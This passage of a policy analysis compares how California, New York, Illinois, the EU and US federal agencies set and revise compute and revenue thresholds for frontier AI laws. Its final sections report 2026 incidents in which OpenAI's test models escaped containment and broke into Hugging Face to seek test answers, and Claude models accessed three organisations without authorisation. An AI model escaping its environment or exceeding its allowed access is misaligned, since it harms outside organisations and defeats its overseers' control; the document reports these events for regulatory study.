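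| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from the company's internal use of its models | Not required | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

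Under the Act, a large developer explains in its framework how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it tests for that capability and how it responds to the results. The Act sets no standard of its own for how safe a model must be. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These duties work much like the EU's code of practice. They can stay current without action by the Legislature, but the Legislature must act to keep the Act's definitions current.

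SB 53 counts a person as a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A company that downloads a model somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and refines it with another 4 × 10^25 therefore appears to have no obligations under SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered that company if the refinement cost more than $10 million.

### The yearly review of the definitions

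Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the review clause. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are also well resourced. The department must take five factors into account:

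1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition where this is consistent with the Act's purposes.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. How early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, ideally before training or deployment.
4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

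Training compute and revenue do better on the last three factors than capability tests, which need a finished model. Even training compute does poorly on the fifth, since outsiders often have to estimate it.

The list does not include danger, but the department can still consider it because it must assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the Act. SB 53 directs the department to look for models at the frontier, the same choice the EU made, whereas SB 1047 directed the agency to look for models likely to cause critical harm. In one of its findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need additional legislation. For now, the Act encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it.

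Given the Act's aim, the argument for raising the 10^26 compute threshold is simple. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest training runs of late 2026 use around fifty times as much. The revenue test is harder to assess, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells almost nothing falls in the lighter tier, even though it is well resourced in the ordinary sense.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) overstates the effect of the yearly assessment when it describes the law as "designed to evolve" and presents the assessment as the remedy for "scope creep", its term for this kind of drift. The National Law Review does the same when it infers from the review that the law's scope will probably change over time. The department sends the Legislature a report, but the clause does not require legislators to vote on it or even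 reply. If they do nothing, the old threshold stays in place, whereas in the EU a new threshold can take effect without any response from legislators.

The Department of Technology collected outside views through an online form and said it would review only responses received before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name. The register in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed as of 7 August 2026, but the department had until the new year to file.

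### From evidence to a new definition

Suppose the department recommends a higher threshold on the last permitted day, based on input received by June 2026. A legislator introduces a bill in January 2027, the Legislature passes it by the end of its session in September, and the governor signs it in the autumn. As an ordinary statute, it takes effect on 1 January 2028. The revision lag, counted from the closing date for input, is 19 months.

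The Legislature could act faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber. SB 53 went from Wiener's July announcement to Newsom's signature in just under twelve weeks. At that pace, an urgency bill introduced in early January could become law around the end of March, for a lag of ten months.

Under SB 1047, the agency's regulation would have been due on the same day as the department's report. If the agency had worked from evidence of the same age and the regulation had taken effect by the deadline, the lag would have been seven months.

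| Route | New definition applies | Revision lag | Growth in frontier training compute | Growth in the length of task models can complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 regulation, on time | January 2027 | 7 months | 2.6-fold | 4-fold |
| SB 53 report, then an urgency statute | End of March 2027 | 10 months | 4-fold | 7-fold |
| SB 53 report, then an ordinary statute | January 2028 | 19 months | 13-fold | 39-fold |

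The growth figures assume that compute and task length keep growing at their late-2026 rates. On METR's slower estimate from January 2026, task length would grow about 21-fold over the longest lag, which is 19 months. In that time, OpenAI and Anthropic would together release about 30 flagship models at their 2026 rate.

The department could shorten the lag by using newer evidence than the submissions. If it considered developments up to the end of November 2026, the ordinary route would take 13 months. It could also recommend a number that suits 2028. Even so, the first revision would take effect on the day the department's second report was due. Legislators following the yearly cycle would therefore be due new advice to update the number each time a change took effect.

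SB 1047's twelve-month advantage over an ordinary statute depended on the agency finishing on time. California agencies must publish a proposed regulation, give the public at least 45 days to comment and submit the final text for legal review. The European Commission finished its first review of the AI Act's lists more than nine months late. A similar delay in California would have used up most of the twelve months, and an urgency statute would then have been faster than the agency.

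The lag does more harm when the law needs extending than when it needs narrowing. If the Legislature never raises the threshold, more companies will have to publish a page or two of basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. That is a small burden, and the $500 million revenue test exempts most of them from the heavier duties. But a company whose model falls below the 10^26 threshold has no duties under SB 53, however dangerous the model turns out to be, and would have none for the whole 19 months.

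### New bills before the first review

By December 2026, California's politicians had moved well ahead of the review. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new safety rules for AI. Two months later, the Government Operations Agency published recommendations developed with four outside experts. They are separate from the Department of Technology's report on definitions and go much further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during and after training. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without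 human input.

Some of Newsom's proposal had been in SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and a shutdown capability. He vetoed that bill 26 months before proposing a stronger version of those measures.

Four lawmakers then drafted bills based on the recommendations. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the governor planned another order in December so that agencies could begin preparing before the bills passed. The order could shorten the months it usually takes to get a regulator working after a law passes, though companies' duties would not start any earlier. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent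 audits of AI companies, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

On 7 December, less than twelve weeks after Newsom's September order, lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The scheduled review had begun gathering views before June but had not yet made its first recommendation.

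One of the new bills would also define its scope differently. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator want to slow the development of AI. Their bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It is aimed at the five fastest-moving companies, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

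A rule that covers the top five keeps up with the frontier without anyone changing a number, although someone has to decide which five are moving fastest. The quarterly adjustment would let a state office change a legal limit more often than SB 1047 would have. Legislators refused to give the Attorney General a weaker power in 2025, so it is far from certain that this one will survive.

### New York and Illinois

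AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for both.

Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, before California's bill had taken its final form, and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical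 safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office can use them to settle details, such as what an incident report must contain, without going back to the legislature. Rulemaking is less useful for changing who the law covers, because an agency's general power to carry out a statute does not let it rewrite a number in that statute. The agency needs an explicit grant to do that, like the one in SB 1047.

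Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, about a year and a half after the signing.

California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Illinois adopted one ten months later, with a start date two years earlier than the one California had dropped. Only a few companies are large enough to be subject to these requirements, and most of them do business in all three states. A company that hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois will face stricter scrutiny than California requires, even though California has not amended its law. Successive laws in different states can thus change the rules these companies face faster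 than any one state updates its own law, provided that the next legislature wants to add requirements.

### Whether a shared definition is harder to change

Definitions become harder to change once several states have copied them. A state that changes its own creates a mismatch with the others, and companies that have built their compliance around a single test will lobby against the change. States also have no procedure for changing a threshold together, and each has its own legislative session, governor and effective dates.

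California's review clause barely addresses this problem. The first of its five factors covers international standards and federal law but does not mention other states' laws. The department could consider the New York and Illinois laws under its broader duty to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", if it decides that three state laws amount to such a standard.

Raising a threshold is probably harder than lowering it, because one state can tighten the rules for much of the industry, but loosening them takes all the states with such laws, or a federal law that overrides them. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a company with a model at 3 × 10^26 and enough revenue would still have to publish a framework for New York. The company would gain little from the change, so it would have little reason to lobby for it in California alone. If California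 alone lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, every company subject to California law with a model above that figure would have new duties, whatever the other states did.

In practice, the shared number is more a political obstacle than a legal one. New York's amendments show that a state will change its definition to match other states'. A well-argued first report from California's Department of Technology could lead other states to change theirs, by giving their legislators a new number to copy without having to pay for the research.

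### Who should decide which companies the law covers

There is a good democratic argument for leaving the definition to the legislature, as California did. The definition determines who must publish safety plans and who can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice more easily than they can a department that specialises in government computer systems. An agency with power over the threshold could also expand its own remit or come under pressure from the companies it regulates.

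Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report to the Legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will report on whistleblower disclosures. A legislature that fixes the law's scope for a year or two and then revises it using these reports may make a better choice than an agency working to an annual deadline. However, the Department of Technology stopped taking submissions seven months before the first reports are due, so its initial advice on definitions will benefit little from them.

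The democratic argument is strongest for decisions about values, such as whether the law should cover dangerous models or only leading ones. Legislators already made that decision in SB 53 by stating what each definition is for. How much computation now marks the frontier is a technical question that legislators have no particular advantage in answering, and they have many other demands on their time. Sending the number back to them every year also reopens it to bargaining, and in 2025 a few weeks of bargaining raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

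SB 1047 offered a reasonable compromise. The Legislature stated the aim and fixed the $100 million cost test, so the agency could not have extended the law to small developers. The agency would have had to act every year, with the agreement of a board that had members chosen by both the governor and the Legislature. The European Commission, which has no such deadline, has never used its power over the EU threshold. A fixed date would have made such inaction harder, though SB 1047 set no penalty for missing it.

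The cost test was also the weak point of the compromise, because it would have kept the agency from covering a cheap but dangerous model. California would have needed a new statute for such a model under either bill. It would still be better to save the Legislature's time for those cases and let an agency keep the ordinary threshold up to date.

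## US federal rules: thresholds made and withdrawn by the executive

The threshold of 10^26 operations that California and New York wrote into statute first appeared in a federal executive order. President Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, and within three months the Commerce Department was collecting information from AI companies under it. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A second Biden-era measure would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the measure.

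### How a federal agency makes a rule

Agencies make most binding federal rules by notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

1. The agency drafts a rule. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, normally within 90 days.
2. The agency publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the statute that gives it the power to act.
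3. Anyone may comment. The Act sets no minimum period, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency answers the significant comments and writes a final rule, which goes back to the White House for review.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

The agency must also send each rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure for striking it down, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). In 2009 GAO, which audits the executive for Congress, reviewed 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years to make on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Most of that time goes into drafting and answering comments, since the fixed waiting periods add up to only a few months.

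An agency can skip the draft and the comments if it has "good cause", for instance when waiting would be dangerous. Rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt, and so are policy statements and interpretations that create no new duties. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls from these procedures and from the usual form of court review. The Commerce Department therefore often issues these controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the department asks for comments.

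In June 2024 the Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to read old statutes in new ways. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, the Court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since Congress passed the law. Congress can also expressly grant an agency discretion, and courts then mainly check that the agency has stayed within the limits.

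This matters for AI because most statutes agencies can use predate frontier models. A federal law that expressly let an agency set and change a compute threshold would largely avoid the problem.

### Executive Order 14110

A president can issue an executive order without a comment period or a vote, but only to exercise powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to check whether American industry can support national defence.

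The duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, who held a model's weights, how they protected those weights and what their safety tests had found.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters were covered, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary set a definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences need far less computation than chatbots, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

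The default threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching it takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of xAI's July 2024 cluster. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The defaults meant that companies still had duties if the department did nothing. But the order set no date for an update, and neither does the provision that lets the European Commission change the EU's threshold "when necessary".

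### The reporting rule that never became final

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. On 11 September, BIS proposed a permanent rule and gave the public 30 days to comment. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology", according to BIS.

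The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the main threshold but changed the other two.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Peak of 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 Gbit/s, all in one data centre | The same peak, links faster than 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |

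Every quarter, a company would have told BIS about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that was above the thresholds. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting.

BIS therefore used its power to update the technical conditions within a year, at least for clusters. It had little reason to change the threshold for models, because 10^26 operations then exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". By mid-2025 xAI's Grok-3 had exceeded that threshold more than fourfold, but the order had already been withdrawn, so it is unknown whether BIS would have raised the threshold as more models passed it.

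The proposal is also an example of the kind of rule that Loper Bright puts at risk. BIS published it less than eleven weeks after the decision, and much of its legal explanation ties safety reports to the needs of companies that make tanks, sensors and security software. A challenger could have argued that a power to study the defence industry does not cover permanent quarterly reports on commercial AI models. BIS would have had a decent answer, because the Act gives the president fairly express discretion to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he considers necessary.

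The rule did not become final, so courts never had to settle the point. Trump revoked the order 101 days after the comment period closed. The department's regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the final stage that September, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). By December 2026, there was no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal.

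The legal power behind the rule remained in place. BIS had based its proposal on the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegates the president's power to the Commerce Department, so a later administration could probably demand the same reports without asking Congress.

### A control designed to move with open models

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule that took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration. It set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of some models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

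The control on weights started at 10^26 operations, with two exemptions. It did not apply to weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, or to a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that was less powerful than the strongest published model. If a developer had published a model more powerful than half the closed models then under control, that half would have become free to export at once, without BIS changing the rule.

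The reasoning is that a licence requirement protects little if a foreign buyer can download something better. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the related point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The security rules in the EU's code of practice contain a similar exemption.

This mechanism would have corrected for drift without an official having to notice that the number was out of date. But it could only loosen the control, so a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations would have stayed outside it. A foreign company could have weakened an American export control by publishing a strong model. An exporter would also have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, which is harder than adding up training compute. BIS never enforced the rule, so how much these problems would have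 mattered is unknown.

### Two days to stop the rule and 18 months to repeal it

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. In the announcement, the department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine the announcement. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which remained in the federal code. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, because it changed what companies had to do, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. By then the refusal had been in effect for a year. GAO's opinion could not force Commerce to enforce the original rule.

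Replacing the rule was much slower than suspending it. Commerce had hoped to propose a new framework in August 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). A week before the withdrawal, Commerce had said that new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people who had seen the draft thought it was also quite burdensome.

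The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This was another interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, with comments due within 60 days. It removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

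The 18-month wait occurred because the administration had to agree on what should replace the old rule. Procedure does not explain the wait, since Commerce could have used the same kind of rule to repeal the old one in May 2025.

### Acts of Congress and model releases

Congress is usually slower than the executive, though the evidence on how much slower is thin. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI whose latest activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. They report that several measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, with examples of 435, 445 and 664 days. For comparison, they note that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

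The three measures are examples rather than an average, and none regulates frontier AI. The slowest concerns hydrology research fellowships, with AI as a possible topic. The others cover training for government procurement staff and human trafficking. A bill on frontier models would attract much more opposition, but Congress might also treat it as more urgent, so the examples are a poor guide to how long one would take. GPT-5.1 was a modest update to GPT-5, and a new release does not always require a new rule.

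The study's main purpose was to measure which risks federal documents cover, and its evidence on this is stronger. Hung and colleagues found that only nine of the 684 documents mentioned risks from AI agents interacting with each other, and only one discussed them in any detail. They warn that legislation written for older risks may miss newer ones.

### Speed or a change of government

The two Biden-era rules took different routes but were withdrawn within months of each other. The federal record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that rules made quickly are also withdrawn quickly.

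| | How the government made it | First duty on companies | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The president's signature | A survey, after 88 days | The next president revoked it after less than 15 months |
| Reporting rule | A draft for public comment, ten months after the order | None | It never became final |
| AI Diffusion Rule | An interim final rule, with comments afterwards | Most duties due after four months | The next administration stopped enforcement two days before they were due |

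Haste does not explain these failures, because the reporting rule went through a slower process than the AI Diffusion Rule and did no better. BIS tested its questions in a survey, published a draft and asked for comments, but had not finished when the administration changed. A faster procedure would at least have put the rule into the Code of Federal Regulations.

Even that might not have saved it, since the AI Diffusion Rule was already in the Code of Federal Regulations and the new administration stopped it with a press release. This may have been easier because the rule was rushed out a week before the handover and, as Morrison Foerster notes, industry and American allies protested against it. A rule that companies had spent a year complying with might have had more defenders. Still, the Biden administration did not abandon either measure, and both collapsed within four months of its leaving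 office. The change of government therefore looks like the main cause, though two measures are a small sample.

The change of government was enough to end the rules because they rested on an executive order, which a president can issue or revoke alone. Repealing a statute with the same threshold would have required majorities in both chambers of Congress. An unwilling administration could still neglect to enforce the statute, but a later one could resume enforcement without starting again.

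The withdrawal of the draft in March 2026 shows that executive policy can be unsettled even without an election. The same administration wrote the draft and dropped it 15 days after sending it for review. The withdrawal changed no company's duties, but anyone planning to build a data centre abroad had to guess at the rules for another eight months.

### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government's most detailed AI rules now concern access to chips. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores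 about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

The effect of this threshold will also change over time, because fewer chips will be needed to reach it as they get faster. Commerce can change the threshold by the same quick procedure. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add others after consulting one other senior official.

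The executive can also act on a single model. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Commerce was about to lift controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A control on a named model needs no threshold and cannot become outdated as a threshold can, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether its next model will face one.

No federal statute has replaced the 10^26 reporting threshold, which survives in state laws. Some federal politicians want to override those laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November technology companies were preparing for an executive order on state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The order Trump signed in December 2025 directs the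 Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. California's SB 53 remained in force a year later, and the New York and Illinois laws were still on schedule.

SB 53's instruction to align with federal definitions has little effect for now, because the executive had withdrawn the obvious candidate eight months before Newsom signed the bill. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own threshold, the United States would have no general reporting threshold for frontier models. A later president might restore the federal reporting requirement by executive order, but an order could not bring back the state laws.

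## The capability jump and agent incidents of 2026

Two events in 2026 tested how these laws handle sudden change. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic then found three similar cases of its own. The European Commission gained the power to demand answers from AI companies on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

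### A model seven months ahead of trend

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and infrastructure organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. In June it released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

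Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

Anthropic's later figures do not settle that question. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber policy at the company, told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that in Glasswing's first month about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. She also said that most of the benefit does not require the most powerful model, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Fifty organisations searching hard with an older model would also have found many flaws.

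Mythos appeared 117 days before the EU's enforcement powers began. On the earlier trend, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have appeared around November 2026, three months after they began. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and model access would become mandatory only in August (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Until then the Commission depended on cooperation. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, though it was not obliged to.

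The Commission's other response was a non-legislative action plan, which it drew up with member states, AI companies and industry (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The US Commerce Department acted more forcefully, briefly imposing export controls on the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The July incidents

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them already released to the public, could hack with their usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, then announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

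Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Guru told the hearing that these models had not broken out of their test environment, because an outside contractor had left it connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's case therefore began with a human error, unlike OpenAI's, which was a failure to contain its models.

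Meta also disclosed incidents. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Powers in place at each date

| Period in 2026 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 1 August | Duties on the most capable models apply, but the Commission cannot compel answers or impose fines | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and large ones must also summarise catastrophic risks from internal use |
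| From 2 August | The Commission can demand information and access, restrict a model and fine its provider | No change |
| From 10 August | Detailed rules for evaluations, urgent measures and formal proceedings also apply | No change |

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and a company can be fined just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

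The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can use its powers without first opening formal proceedings. It can ask for access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and it can make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding. Before the Commission imposes any fine, the company has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

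The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. The July incidents happened before its power to fine began on 2 August, although the duties themselves had applied since August 2025. No case has tested whether it can fine a company for conduct that ended before 2 August. A failing that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment still in use, would be easier to punish.

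### From disclosure to official action

| Official act | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California Assembly hearing | 10 August | 20 |
| AI Office's first formal requests for information | 24 August | 34 |
| Governor Newsom's order for new AI safety rules | 18 September | 59 |
| Special meeting of the EU's scientific panel | 9 October | 80 |
| Press report of EU requests about the incidents | 14 October | 85 |
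| New bills in the California Legislature | 7 December | 139 |

The hearing makes California look quicker than it was, because legislators had scheduled it before the incidents became public.

The AI Office sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the requests asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats as the Act's first test.

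On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

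### Staff and outside experts

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. Virkkunen had earlier said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit. The counts of 36 and over 40 may cover slightly different groups, but both are far below the 100 safety staff that the leading drafters of the EU's code of practice wanted. OpenAI told the California hearing that its outside advisers were helping it review billions of agent actions. A unit of 36 could check samples of such a record, but it would have to rely on the company or hired experts for the rest.

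The Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which it appointed on 1 June for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). If the panel issues a qualified alert about a model, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The Commission has not mentioned any alert about the July incidents in its accounts of the panel's work.

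The special meeting on 9 October covered loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement. Panel members then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The panel was useful because it already existed, but it was only seven weeks old when OpenAI made its disclosure, and in late November its members were still deciding the scope of their initial work.

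### Tests of models before release

The EU's duties apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the market, meaning they make it available in the EU. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before then. Some lawyers say this exemption means the Act does not cover the July tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

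Both positions have some support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The mention of development would have little purpose if nothing before release counted. But a general duty to consider development does not clearly override an express exemption.

The argument for the exemption is weakest for the OpenAI model that was already public, since testing it can hardly count as testing before release. The lawyers' case is much stronger for the unreleased model. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system, and an accident does not fit that description well.

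The Commission may be able to avoid the question. Both companies sell models in the EU, so the AI Office can ask whether those models comply. The code of practice requires signatories to take account of incidents and near misses, so the Commission could examine what a company learned from the events of July before releasing its next model.

The exemption lets researchers experiment without meeting requirements written for products. It works well as long as an unreleased model can do little harm to outsiders, but an agent that gets onto the internet can harm them before it is released. Changing the exemption would take a new statute.

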